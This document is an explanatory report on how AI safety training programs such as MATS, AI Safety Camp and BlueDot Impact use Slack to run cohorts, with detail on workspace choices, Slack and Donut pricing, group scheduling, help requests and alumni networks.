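# Slack in AI safety training programs and remote research camps: running cohorts and keeping collaboration going afterwards

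## The programs and what they use Slack for

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for newcomers, estimates that only a few thousand people work on the problem. Much of the training happens outside universities, in programs that last from a week to a few months. Each program admits a group of people and gives them a syllabus or a research project. Participants, staff and supervisors often talk between meetings on Slack, a commercial chat service that many companies use for internal messages.

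Three programs cover most of the range of formats. MATS pays researchers to work full-time in shared offices. AI Safety Camp organizes mostly unpaid teams whose members may never meet in person. BlueDot Impact teaches short online courses that thousands of people have finished.

### Workspaces, channels, threads and direct messages

A workspace is one organisation's closed area on Slack, with its own members, channels and settings. Program staff create it and invite people, and only those who accept can read and post. One person can belong to many workspaces in the same app, which matters in a field where people go from program to program. The MATS staff page lists a research manager who changed careers after a BlueDot course and AI Safety Camp, and another who led research at the camp and took part in two rounds of MATS. People like these may already have several workspaces they neglect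 when they join a new one.

People in a Slack workspace talk in channels, which are named chat rooms. Any member can find and join an open channel, but people need an invitation to join a private one. The AI Alignment Slack, a large workspace that belongs to no single program, has channels for general topics, specific fields and local groups, according to the directory *In-person AI safety communities*, which also covers online groups. A training program might have one channel for announcements, one for introductions and a private one for each small group.

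A thread is a string of replies under a single message. If a participant posts a puzzling graph and five people argue about it in a thread, the channel shows only the original message and a count of replies. This keeps a busy channel readable, but members who never open the thread can easily miss what the five decided. A direct message is a private conversation between two or a few members, outside any channel. Direct messages suit personal matters better than technical questions, because a technical answer posted in a channel can also help anyone who later has the same problem.

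Unlike on an email list, someone who joins a channel in week three can read the messages from week one, if the organisation's payment plan allows it. Much of an organiser's work on Slack is deciding which conversations belong in which of these places and who can see them.

### MATS

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a research fellowship in which each fellow works on a project under one or more mentors. The mentors are experienced researchers, most of whom work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. A research manager on MATS's staff helps keep the project moving and usually meets with both the fellow and the mentor every week.

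MATS usually runs for twelve weeks. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten, from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. It was the first autumn cohort, part of a move to three fellowships a year. The next cohort returns to twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and MATS is offering those fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

There are more cohorts now, and they are larger. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort to that date. MATS now counts 631 alumni.

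Most fellows work in Berkeley, California, and the rest mainly in London. MATS considers remote participation case by case, depending mostly on the mentor, and is reserving it for exceptional candidates for the coming winter. After the main program, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which they can spend in Berkeley, London or elsewhere. More than 80% of those who apply get it. MATS reported that 75 fellows from a cohort of 98, evidently the summer 2025 one, were continuing.

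The MATS extension typically starts about two weeks after the main program, so the program ends on different dates for different people. The gap between the autumn and winter cohorts is under seven weeks. This is awkward for whoever runs the workspace, because a new cohort arrives while many members of the last one, and probably some from the one before, are still at work.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time, fully online program that lasts about three months. It exists largely for people who live far from the field's two centres, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A would-be project lead proposes a project, the organisers help improve the plan, and the lead then chooses a team from the applicants. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. The camp's listed projects range from a channel of short videos about losing control of AI to research on "probes", simple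 classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour.

In its call for project leads, AI Safety Camp scheduled an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, project work from 12 January to 19 April, and then final presentations. Teams meet weekly and arrange their other hours themselves. Leads must put in at least ten hours a week, and the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* entry gives the same figure for team members. The organisers had no money for stipends when they published the call, and said any late grant would go only to participants in low-income countries.

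The same tracker entry records 27 projects, which would mean perhaps a hundred people. This estimate assumes roughly four people to a team, based on AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for its 2026 edition, which budgeted for 150 or more people if the camp could host 40 projects. The camp had 150 participants in 2024. Some teams are larger, such as the five members AI Safety Camp lists for a 2025 project on expanding PauseAI, a campaign group. Another edition is on its way, since cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a page on a personal website, gives 13 to 29 November as the period for team applications.

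Very few people run the camp. The fundraiser proposed salaries for two organisers, and a third if donors gave more. One organiser wrote in a reply to it that organisers spend more than half their time on general communications and logistics. The camp therefore benefits a good deal when teams can settle questions without asking the organisers.

AI Safety Camp has no formal extension. It advises new teams not to commit to anything beyond the official dates, but encourages those that work well together to continue for as long as they like, and some do.

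### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact reports more than 10,000 alumni, about sixteen times as many as MATS. Its online courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people begin with AGI Strategy, a course on where AI is heading and what would make it go well (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They can then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. BlueDot also gives grants, runs some in-person programs and holds weekly events, both remote and in person.

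In these programs, "cohort" can mean either everyone who takes a course in the same round or a small discussion group led by a facilitator. Rounds follow each other quickly. For AGI Strategy, cleverhack lists an application deadline of 8 November 2026, and BlueDot Impact gives another of 29 November. A workspace that takes in every round gets new members almost continuously, and most of them don't know the people already there.

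A third-party directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, lists the BlueDot Impact Community, an invitation-only Slack for participants and facilitators. BlueDot's homepage does not mention Slack.

### Three uses, unequally documented

A program can use a Slack workspace to coordinate a group, keep participants in touch with their mentors, and keep people connected after the program ends. When coordination fails, a group misses its meeting, and when a mentor stops replying, a participant may spend a week on the wrong experiment. But an alumni channel can fall out of use without inconveniencing anyone, so organisers may be slow to notice.

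Mentoring is the use of Slack with the best public evidence. MATS tells applicants to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, "with more frequent communication via Slack". Some mentors add their own terms. According to MATS, one mentor who supervises work on AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) told applicants for summer 2026 that daily updates on Slack were "very useful" and that replies typically came within two days.

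There is less evidence about group coordination. The directory entry shows that BlueDot's participants and facilitators share a Slack community but doesn't describe what they do there. AI Safety Camp's call specifies a weekly team meeting but names no chat tool, so it isn't evidence about Slack use.

MATS advertises "an active global alumni network" but doesn't tell applicants whether it runs through a Slack workspace, a mailing list or in-person events.

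### Offices, calls and the hours in between

A MATS fellow in Berkeley can walk over to a colleague to ask about the colleague's failing code. MATS provides housing, lunch and dinner, and says its fellows collaborate daily in its offices. In a testimonial on the same page, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because the program let people get to know each other and learn what others were working on before anyone had to commit to anything. MATS chose to display the testimonial, so it is hardly neutral, but his explanation is believable and does not depend on chat.

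Mentors often work elsewhere, and may be present for only one of the 40 hours a week that a fellow owes the program. In an in-person fellowship, Slack therefore probably matters less between fellows than between a fellow and a mentor in another building or country. An exception is the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, where fellows work in its offices and MATS notes that two or three hours a week with the mentor is not uncommon. Slack also becomes more important between fellows when one of them spends the extension working remotely, because that fellow keeps the same project and perhaps the same mentor but no longer sees the others at lunch.

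AI Safety Camp teams worked remotely. The project period in 2026 lasted fourteen weeks, so a member who gave ten hours a week worked about 140 hours. If the weekly call lasted an hour, the team spent 14 of those hours together. During the other 126, members had to write to each other or arrange an extra call. Silence is also harder to interpret than in an office, because teammates can't tell whether a quiet volunteer is busy, stuck or gone. AI Safety Camp's organisers argued in their fundraiser that stipends act as a commitment device. A team without stipends therefore depends more on regular contact to hold it together.

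BlueDot's courses probably rely least on chat while they are running, because the syllabus already sets what everyone reads and discusses, leaving little to arrange between sessions. People who take a course in a single intensive week may hardly have time for side conversations, while part-time participants have days between discussions in which to ask questions or lose track of the material. The difficulty comes after the course, because there are so many graduates that two picked at random have most likely never spoken. MATS alumni from the same summer, by contrast, have eaten together for weeks.

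### What outsiders can and cannot know

Nobody outside these programs can read their Slack workspaces, and no public dataset of their messages seems to exist. The programs' research topics are easier to study. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, AI Safety Camp and two other programs for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, and sorted them by theme to see which research areas the field was favoring. An outsider can do that in a few evenings, but only a workspace's administrators could attempt a similar analysis of the conversations behind the research.

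The directory describes BlueDot's Slack community as "Very active" but doesn't define the term. An active member could be someone who opened the workspace in the past week or someone who posted in it, and the two counts can differ widely. For example, 500 people might open a workspace in a week while only 20 post.

MATS writes its pages for applicants. The mentor reply times on them are intentions stated before the program starts, and no one has published how long replies actually took. The sentence about frequent communication via Slack is a standard answer, repeated word for word on the pages for summer 2025, summer 2026 and autumn 2026. It shows what MATS expects of its mentors, but it isn't evidence of how much they use Slack.

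Besides such pages, there are organisers' retrospectives, alumni surveys and studies of comparable groups elsewhere, all of which have their own biases. Organisers may be more willing to write up a round that went well than one that lost momentum, and alumni surveys are more likely to reach people who still read their messages, so both tend to make contact after a program look longer-lasting than it is. Studies of other remote groups avoid that problem, but their subjects are often employees, who have a salary and a manager to keep them replying.

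## Choosing a workspace and paying for it

An organiser who chooses Slack has to decide early how long the workspace should last. They can open a new workspace for each round and abandon it afterwards, or keep a single workspace for every round. A small program can also ask for a few channels in a workspace that somebody else runs. MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot don't advertise which Slack plan, if any, they pay for, so outsiders can only estimate their costs from Slack's published terms.

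### New, permanent or shared

If each cohort gets a new workspace, everyone in it is taking part in the same round, so someone looking for others to work through week three's reading with reaches only people who have the same reading to do. But newcomers can't search earlier participants' questions, and alumni end up with another workspace they're likely to neglect. Separate workspaces would also suit MATS badly, because its cohorts and extensions overlap and staff could have four in use at once.

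A permanent workspace avoids this. Fellows can go from the main program into the extension without changing workspaces, and newcomers can find a fix posted a year ago if the program pays to keep old messages. BlueDot's rounds follow each other so closely that separate workspaces probably wouldn't work there. But a permanent workspace accumulates people who are no longer involved, and a participant who wrote frankly in an open channel in 2024 may not have expected the class of 2026 to read it.

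A program can partly combine the two with Slack Connect, which lets people in separate workspaces share a channel. A new cohort's workspace could, for example, share one channel with an alumni workspace. According to Slack's pricing page, shared channels require a paid plan, as free workspaces get only one-to-one messages with outsiders. Each plan below the most expensive one covers a single workspace, so a program that wanted full features in both would have to pay for both.

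The AI Alignment Slack is the obvious host for a program that doesn't want its own workspace. The front page of the directory AISafety.com, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, lists it as the "largest real-time community" in the field, where "thousands" of people answer questions and share opportunities. The listing doesn't include an exact count or the name of whoever runs the workspace.

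An organiser should find that out before moving a round into a host's workspace, because the host's administrators choose the payment plan and decide how long messages are kept and who can stay. A reading group of eight risks little under this arrangement, and its members needn't move anywhere when the group ends. A research team with unpublished results has more reason to want its own administrators.

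### Who gets in

BlueDot's Slack is invitation-only, but AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course from which BlueDot's courses grew, was more open. It published its reading list for anyone to use, and in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo invited people reading independently to apply to join the course's Slack. That copy of the curriculum predates the February 2023 round and is now obsolete, so it is evidence only of past practice.

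Other groups in the field have made different choices about who can join. Anyone can join the AI Safety Accountability Programme's Slack through a link in *Getting started*. The programme's founder set up the Slack in September 2022 to help people stick to their own study goals. People who want to join a Slack for those building up the alignment field have to message a named organiser with an overview of their involvement, according to LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*.

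Independent learners probably gain the most from joining the workspace, since they have no discussion group to ask when a paper makes no sense. Admitting them also creates more work, because somebody must read their applications or, if there are none, deal with spam and with people who haven't done the reading. An application form seems a sensible compromise for a course, particularly as newcomers can't see the private cohort channels. Admissions also affect the budget, because on a paid plan Slack starts charging for new members on the day they accept the invitation.

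### What Slack charges

Slack's free plan costs nothing however many people join, but members can read and search only the last 90 days of messages and files. Slack hides older ones and permanently deletes them once they are a year old, under a rule that took effect on 26 August 2024 (Slack, *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*). Upgrading to a paid plan restores any hidden messages and files that haven't been deleted. The free plan also limits a workspace to ten added apps (Slack, *Usage limits for free workspaces*).

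The cheapest paid plan, Pro, keeps the whole history. It costs $7.25 per member per month with annual billing or $8.75 with monthly billing. Business+ costs $15 or $18, respectively. Its most useful addition for a training program is probably that administrators can export everything, including private channels and direct messages. In June 2025, Slack raised the annual-billing price of Business+ from $12.50 but did not change the price of Pro (Slack, 2025). These prices were still current on 25 November 2026, when Toolradar last checked them for *Slack Pricing 2026* (2026).

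Slack doesn't charge for everyone who has an account. Under its Fair Billing Policy, a member who hasn't used Slack for more than 28 days becomes inactive, and the organisation gets a credit for the rest of the period it has paid for. Slack's *The difference between inactive and deactivated billing status* says that inactive members keep their access, and Slack charges for them again only if they come back. Guests restricted to one channel are free. Toolradar's claim that Slack charges for every user, active or not, contradicts Slack's policy and would lead an organiser with many inactive alumni to budget far too much.

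Since July 2023, any action within a 28-day period has been enough for a person to count as active, as Slack's *FAQ* on the change explains. An organiser should assume that this includes someone who only opens a channel to read it.

Eligible charities get Slack's Pro plan free for workspaces of up to 250 members and at 85% off for larger ones. They also get 85% off Business+ at any size. An organisation needs recognised charitable status to qualify, and a program that opens a new workspace for each round must apply again each time.

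Some charities don't qualify, including any organisation that "attempts to influence public opinion", which might rule out a program that trains campaigners. Slack also excludes alumni groups. It lists them with school and college bodies, so the rule may not be meant for alumni of a research fellowship, but the decision is at Slack's sole discretion. A university AI safety group could try the education discount instead, which is also 85%. The workspace's owner must have an email address from a recognised educational institution, and more members must have such addresses than work addresses.

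### The bill for 200 participants and for 10,000 alumni

Pro costs $87 per active member per year at the annual rate. The table applies Slack's prices to a round of 200 people who all use the workspace throughout the year, and to 10,000 alumni of whom the same 1,000 use it at least once every 28 days. The charity rows assume the discount comes off the annual rate.

| Plan | 200 participants, all active | 10,000 alumni, 1,000 active |
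|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 |
| Pro, paid annually | $17,400 | $87,000 |
| Pro, paid monthly | $21,000 | $105,000 |
| Pro, charity discount | $0 | $13,050 |
| Business+, paid annually | $36,000 | $180,000 |
| Business+, charity discount | $5,400 | $27,000 |

Few programs need to pay for a whole year of Slack to run a three-month round. Three months of Pro for 200 people costs $5,250 when paid monthly, or about $2,600 for new customers, who currently get half off their first three months. Annual billing has a lower monthly rate, but if everyone leaves after three months, the program gets most of its $17,400 back only as credit, which it can't turn into cash and which expires when the paid plan ends. That credit is useful only if the organisers keep the workspace and can spend it on the next round.

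The alumni figure could rise quickly, because Slack charges for about four weeks each time an inactive member returns. That is a little under $7 at the annual rate. If a reunion announcement brought 4,000 inactive alumni back for one visit each, the bill would rise by nearly $27,000, or about $4,000 with the charity discount.

For an eligible charity, though, price is a weak reason to avoid a permanent workspace. If MATS qualified, the 220 fellows and mentors in its summer 2026 cohort would fit within free Pro, as long as it left out most of its staff and all its earlier alumni. Adding all 631 alumni would exceed the free limit, but the discounted bill for those 851 people would be about $11,100 a year even if they all used the workspace every month.

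### Why the same plan may not suit alumni

A twelve-week program lasts 84 days, so it fits within the free plan's 90-day message history. AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition lasted 99 days from the opening weekend to the end of project work, so a team on free Slack would have lost access to its first discussions while it was writing up its results. A team that kept its decisions in a shared document could manage without those messages.

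The free plan works differently for alumni because they post less often. If an alumni channel gets two posts a month, a returning member on the free plan finds about six messages. Slack hides messages from the program itself after three months and deletes them after a year. An alumnus who remembers an old post with a useful list of funders can't look it up.

Paying solves this, but the price is hard to justify. Slack is a participant's main link to a team or mentor during a program, but an alumnus may open it only to glance at one job advertisement in a month that still costs $8.75. The bill also has no natural end, and it grows with each round for as long as some of the new alumni keep looking in. In *Supporting pop-up communities*, a community manager who has joined or created alumni groups after leaving several jobs calls the 90-day limit "brutal" and says "nobody is going to pay per user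 to upgrade an alumni Slack". That is too pessimistic for programs that get the charity discount, which would pay $13,050 a year for 10,000 alumni, about what MATS pays one fellow in two months. Without the discount, the bill would be $87,000, a large sum for most training programs to spend on a chat service.

A program can also pay for the workspace while a round is running and move it to the free plan afterwards. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, had to plan for such a downgrade in June 2025. It warned members that automatic welcome messages would stop and that some apps would have to be removed (CNCF, 2025). Administrators would keep a copy of the public channels, but members had to save private channels and direct messages themselves, using an open-source tool called slackdump. Small-group discussions on a course all take place in private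 channels, so organisers who plan to downgrade should ask each group to save what it wants while people are still reading their messages.

### Hack Club and the end of a special deal

CNCF had used a free enterprise account for ten years. Four days before the account was due to be downgraded, CNCF announced the change and said it would most likely move to another platform and was evaluating Discord. Salesforce, which owns Slack, then reversed the decision to downgrade the account.

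Hack Club, a nonprofit that teaches teenagers to code, had a worse experience the same year. It had used Slack for nearly eleven years, at first for free and later for $5,000 a year. Mahad Kalam of Hack Club wrote in *Slack is extorting us with a $195k/yr bill increase* that Slack then demanded an extra $50,000 within the week and $200,000 a year from then on. If the club refused, Slack would deactivate the workspace and delete all its messages. The new annual charge was forty times the old one, and the $195,000 in the title is the difference between them.

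Hack Club decided to leave Slack. Dozens of staff and volunteers began rebuilding the club's software connections and moving years of records to Mattermost, an open-source chat program that an organisation can run on its own servers. Meanwhile, Kalam's post spread widely on Hacker News and X, and Slack's chief executive, Denise Dresser, contacted the club and made an offer that Kalam described as better than the previous plan. Hack Club stayed on Slack, according to heise's *Slack puts pressure on non-profit Hack Club*. Neither Kalam's post nor heise's report includes the new terms.

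The figures all come from Hack Club, and heise's report relies on Kalam for them. They are at least plausible given Slack's ordinary prices, since $200,000 would pay for Pro for about 2,300 active members. The demand was so damaging because the club had built its programs around a much lower price and had less than a week to find an alternative.

A training program that pays list prices is less exposed to this kind of shock than one that depends on a discount, because Slack reserves the right to end an organisation's participation in the charity scheme at any time and for any reason. Hack Club got its terms back after a lot of publicity, which a camp with 150 participants could hardly count on. It would be safer to keep copies of important material outside Slack from the start.

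### Slack or Discord

Discord is a chat service that is free and keeps messages indefinitely, according to Toolradar, so it easily beats Slack on price for a large alumni body. CNCF considered it well suited to big communities and praised its moderation tools. Open groups in AI safety have also used it. In *AI safety Discord community requesting help*, an organiser invited "anyone and everyone" to a server with a section for jobs, funding and collaborators, and reported that within the first few days a professor had offered to supervise applications. This early response is encouraging, but it isn't evidence of how the server was doing a year later.

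Slack's main advantage is that many researchers already have it open at work. Slack's pricing page lists OpenAI as a customer, for example. A mentor who has to open a separate app to see a fellow's question will probably see it later. *Supporting pop-up communities* argues similarly that Discord is perfect for alumni who already use it, but that everyone else forgets it exists after a couple of weeks. This is the experience of one person who was developing a rival service, but it fits how most people treat an app they have no other reason to open.

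Slack is therefore the better choice for a fellowship with busy outside mentors. A volunteer community that expects thousands of members and has no charity discount has good reason to prefer Discord. Running Mattermost on its own servers would give a program more control over its data, but someone would have to maintain the servers, which would be a lot to ask of AI Safety Camp's two or three organisers.

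The same community manager had the best results with alumni by combining email with something else, such as regular video meetups. Whichever app a program picks, its organisers can collect an email address from each participant before the final session, preferably a personal one, because a university or employer's address may stop working when the person moves on.

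## Running course groups

Once people have joined the workspace, the organiser has to sort them into groups small enough for everyone to speak in a weekly call. BlueDot Impact's groups had five to eight participants and a facilitator in June 2024, according to its *Alignment participant user interviews*, and it now describes groups of about eight. Each group gets a private cohort channel on Slack, which depends on so few people that a group of five loses almost half its readers when two members drop out.

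### From availability forms to the first call

The organiser starts by asking everyone when they are free, which is surprisingly hard. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran AGI Safety Fundamentals in summer 2021 and used a scheduling site called LettuceMeet. The site showed people in India one hour a day instead of 24, and some people elsewhere thought they were giving their free hours for the first week only. BlueDot later wrote its own tool and made people enter blocks of time long enough for a two-hour session.

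People in a group also need roughly similar backgrounds. EA Cambridge ranked participants by experience and split them into batches of 15, each with three facilitators of similar rank. For each batch, a scheduling algorithm then looked for three weekly times that each suited five participants and a facilitator. Some participants who held back in discussions said they felt less knowledgeable than the rest of their group, so the matching was worth doing even though it didn't always work.

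Staff then add each group to its cohort channel and post the video call link there. The link should also go into a calendar invitation. BlueDot's participants used to reach their calls through the course hub, a website that holds the readings and session details. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a review for BlueDot's own staff, Jones (2024) reported that the hub sometimes stopped responding shortly before sessions, which participants found stressful. BlueDot now puts the link in the hub, the cohort channel and the calendar invitation.

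The facilitator writes the first real message. Chris Strahle, who facilitates biosecurity courses, included a template in a guide for new facilitators that BlueDot Impact published in August 2026. It starts with a few lines about Strahle's career and hobbies, then asks everyone to spend five minutes introducing themselves in the channel before the first call. Two days before each session, Strahle reminds the group to prepare and asks which of the optional exercises each person has picked, so that they don't all prepare the same one. The question is also useful because the replies show who is still reading. The two-day reminder suits BlueDot's five-week format, but not a five-day course, where the next session is usually the following day.

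Groups can agree on discussion norms in their first call. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, written for the March 2024 course, gives participants three minutes to write down suggestions, such as how to signal that they want to speak, and seven minutes to agree on a shortlist. The facilitator can then post the list in the cohort's Slack channel for further discussion, and also uses Slack to follow up on practical questions left open by the call. Under BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, which apply to the whole course, staff may delete unnecessarily rude posts and issue warnings or bans.

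Strahle also uses Slack when someone turns up unprepared. Strahle used to let them listen silently, but found this disruptive, and they often came unprepared the next time too. Now Strahle kindly asks them to reschedule and to say on Slack what got in the way and whether BlueDot could change anything to help. That conversation is better held in a direct message.

Outside the cohort channels, a course needs at least one open channel for questions and another for discussing the subject more widely. Facilitators also need their own channel. On the March 2024 course, they could use theirs to suggest improvements to the session plans. People who run BlueDot's curriculum independently have to set all this up themselves. According to Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, they can use its materials and software without asking, but only people with an official place on a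 course get access to its Slack.

### Summer 2021: 33 groups, some of which disappeared

EA Cambridge's summer 2021 course had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Five facilitators took two groups each, so there were 33 groups of about five people. The groups met for 90 minutes a week over seven weeks, and participants could then spend four weeks on a project of their own. About 120 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. This seems a good result for a voluntary course that took nearly five hours a week in July and August.

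A few groups dwindled to nothing while others thrived. If the other 48 people had been spread evenly, each group would have lost one or two regulars and carried on with three or four. The organiser suspected that some groups were badly matched and that some facilitators needed better vetting or training. Time zones made things worse. A participant who couldn't make one week's call had to miss it, write to the organiser privately or persuade the whole group to move, and missing it was by far the easiest. For the next round, EA Cambridge planned to make it much simpler to switch groups for a week and considered having backup facilitators.

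All of these groups had a cohort channel, so having one can't explain why some lasted and others didn't. The attendance figures measure participation in the course rather than on Slack, and nobody published message counts. The best evidence about Slack itself is one participant's comment that the largest benefit was probably being part of a community "on Slack, in the individual groups, and elsewhere". The organiser picked that comment from the feedback forms, which only 83 of the 168 participants filled in.

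### Pairing people for one-to-one calls

Participants in 2021 said they valued meeting people, but only about ten attended each of the two social events. EA Cambridge also offered an optional channel, #virtual-coffee, where the Donut app randomly paired members for a one-to-one call every week. This is attractive for a remote course because two people can find a time for a call far more easily than thirty can.

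Donut's free plan matched only 24 people at a time, but the course had 196 participants and facilitators. The paid plan cost $479 a month for up to 199 users. The price has since risen to $719 a month for 100 to 199 people, or $599 with annual billing, according to Essence in *Active Users and Billing in Donut*. The table shows what each plan would cost if everyone on the 2021 course had joined the channel.

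| Donut plan | People matched per round, out of 196 | Monthly cost | Monthly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 24 (12%) | $0 | $0 |
| Paid, 2021 price | 196 | $479 | $2.44 |
| Paid, current price, annual billing | 196 | $599 | $3.06 |
| Paid, current price, monthly billing | 196 | $719 | $3.67 |

Donut's free plan still covers 24 people. Any number can join the channel, but Donut draws 24 members at random each round, as Shipper explains in *I'm interested in Donut Intros but I'm wondering*. With 196 people in the channel and seven weekly rounds, the average member would get less than one call during the course, and about four in ten would never get one. The channel was optional and probably much smaller, which would improve everyone's chances. In a channel of 48 people, each member would get a call every other week on average under the free plan.

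The organiser called the paid plan exorbitant but wondered whether it would have been better just to pay. It probably would have been, since two months would have cost $958, or less than $5 a person. In the next round, EA Cambridge offered each facilitator a stipend of £800, which was worth more than the whole $958. The price bands are worth watching, though, because at current monthly rates the 200th person adds $360 a month to the bill.

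BlueDot Impact wrote its own pairing app, *networking-bot*, which matched participants every week, opened a group direct message for each match and sent a follow-up if nobody responded. BlueDot archived the app in May 2024 and no longer uses it. On the March 2024 course, participants also met one-to-one during the first group call, in four rounds of six minutes each. This format is free, and the conversations happen because everyone is already there, but people meet only members of their own group. BlueDot has used its opening events for wider networking. A weekly pairing app would be of little use on a five-day course because it could arrange one call at most.

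### Lively channels and quiet ones

By March 2024 BlueDot had automated far more of the work. Its alignment course produced the most detailed public account of how a course in this field uses Slack. Jones found that people generally considered Slack useful for coordination and networking, but used it in very different ways. Some spent a lot of time in the wider discussion channels, while others mostly stayed in their cohort channel. Some cohort channels were very active, with members sharing resources and arranging to meet in person. In the quieter ones, people mostly discussed joining the call.

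A group can be doing well even if its Slack channel is quiet, because people who talk for two hours every week may have nothing left to say there. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that participants credited the live discussions with helping them understand the material, get to know each other and keep up with the reading. Attendance is therefore a better warning sign than the number of posts. On the June course, it had fallen to 67% by the eighth session, compared with 71% on the March course. At 67%, a group of eight still has about five people on the call, but a group of five has only about three. One more absence would leave the smaller group with two people and a facilitator, so BlueDot's larger groups are a sensible precaution.

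Lens Academy, which also runs online AI safety courses, gives its groups private spaces on Discord. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account of its six-week introductory course, describes members sharing papers and podcasts and often continuing disagreements for several days after the live session. The participant had expected Discord to be mainly for announcements. This is one enthusiastic person's description of one group, and it sounds much like BlueDot's livelier channels, so it isn't a reason to prefer Discord to Slack.

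Lens Academy's accountability partners are a better model. Each participant had the same partner throughout the course, and the two checked every week that they had both done the reading. The writer found it much easier to stay disciplined knowing someone expected them to be prepared. Donut helps people build a network by introducing them to strangers, but a fixed partner seems more likely to keep them on the course. Partners can check in by direct message on Slack, without an extra app. Groups of three might be safer than pairs, because one person dropping out wouldn't leave another alone.

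Some facilitators on the March 2024 course found Slack overwhelming, and one complained of having to read all the facilitators' discussions to work out which parts mattered. Staff could spare facilitators much of this reading by posting anything they need to act on in a separate announcements channel. Slack's paid plans also include AI thread summaries, according to Salesforce's *Slack Pricing*, though facilitators would still have to open each summary and decide whether to trust it.

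### 550 requests for help

During the March 2024 course, BlueDot's core team received about 250 requests on Slack and 300 by email. Jones counted any message that asked the team a question or asked it to do something, but left out general chatter, feedback and requests to facilitators. The course had twelve weekly sessions, including the introductory one, so this was about 46 requests a week. The team had five people at the time, who also had to write a curriculum and run other courses.

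The most common requests were about switching groups. Others were about policies BlueDot had put off settling until participants asked, such as whether they could submit a project late and still get a certificate or a prize. Participants also made many awkward one-off requests, and the team gradually began to refuse more of them.

BlueDot prefers people to ask questions in channels rather than by direct message. If one participant asks in a help channel when projects are due, the others can search for the answer instead of each messaging the staff, at least while the workspace's Slack plan keeps it visible. Another participant may also answer before the staff see the question. Jones reported that more people seemed happy to help each other as the community grew, and that this had saved the team a lot of time and effort.

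Asking a basic question in front of hundreds of people takes some confidence. A facilitator can make this easier by inviting questions in the cohort channel first, then reposting the useful ones in the help channel with the participant's permission. If people keep asking the same question, the answer should go on the course page. On the June 2024 course, several participants and facilitators struggled to find the project deadline, so BlueDot added it to the page.

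Jones wanted to analyse the requests in more detail but hadn't had time, and they weren't easy to export in full from Slack or from Google Groups, which BlueDot used for email. An organiser who wants to know what people keep asking would do better to keep a simple tally during the course.

### Handing questions to a chatbot

In 2024 BlueDot began a pilot with 8ai, which had trained a chatbot on some of the team's past replies. Jones thought the chatbot showed some promise but wasn't perfect. BlueDot doesn't seem to have published results since, or announced an AI assistant for participants in 2025 or 2026. Strahle's guide mentions AI only as a tool participants might use to test their ideas before a session.

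Universities have tried similar tools. MIT Sloan's *New AI Tool Alert* (2025) introduced a chatbot that answered routine questions about schedules and deadlines, with early access limited to ten courses. The school has since retired the chatbot. EPFL's *AI tutors to help answer questions in your course* describes a chatbot that searches a course's own notes and exercises before answering. In a moderated forum, teaching assistants can check its answers before students see them. This would suit a Slack help channel, because staff could correct a wrong date before hundreds of people read it.

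Current AI models can easily find a deadline in a course document, so a chatbot could now answer many routine questions. It would have helped less with questions about switching groups, BlueDot's most common request in 2024, because many of them came from faults in the course hub. It also couldn't have explained the late-submission policy, because BlueDot didn't have one yet.

Lens Academy has an AI tutor, LensCoach, for questions about the subject. It appears beside the reading, explains difficult passages and comments on written answers. The participant who wrote about the course liked being able to clear up a point without leaving the page. A tutor like this might take some questions away from a group's channel, but those are mostly requests for definitions, and this participant's group still had plenty to argue about.

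### Moving people between groups

Participants on the March 2024 course made 1,052 requests to switch group, either for one week or permanently. The course hub handled most of them automatically, but 15% (about 158) needed staff, usually because the participant had found no suitable session through the hub. Staff then had to choose, often at short notice, between overfilling a group and placing someone among people with very different experience.

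Faults in the hub made this much worse, and at one point automatic switching broke. BlueDot later required people to explain why they couldn't attend their normal session or use the automatic system, which cut the number of manual requests quite a bit. Some people may have skipped a session instead, but Jones thought the extra step was probably worth it. BlueDot eventually automated enough that running a course's logistics took about a fifth of one person's working time.

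BlueDot also deliberately regrouped participants when its March 2024 course reached the project phase, putting people with similar projects together so that they could help each other with the subject. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) called this a mistake. The change confused participants, who may also have felt less connected to their new groups than to the people they had been meeting for eight weeks. Staff had to find new meeting times for everyone, then handle the resulting questions and manual switches. On Slack, regrouping presumably meant starting again in an empty channel just when people were beginning to work on their own.

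BlueDot kept groups together for the June course, and the share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%. BlueDot also introduced templates, weekly goals and examples of good projects, so it's impossible to say how much of the rise came from the stable groups. But some participants got less useful feedback because others in their group were working in different areas, which was the problem regrouping had been meant to solve. A course could avoid both problems by keeping groups together and opening a wider channel for each type of project.

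On the March course, BlueDot introduced software that automatically removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row. This was a reasonable idea, since people who never come make it hard to tell how large a group really is. But because of a bug, the software also removed some participants who should have stayed and emailed them to say so. They wrote in to ask why, and staff discovered the bug only fairly late in the course. Absences did not clearly fall, perhaps because the bug also meant that inactive people were not removed.

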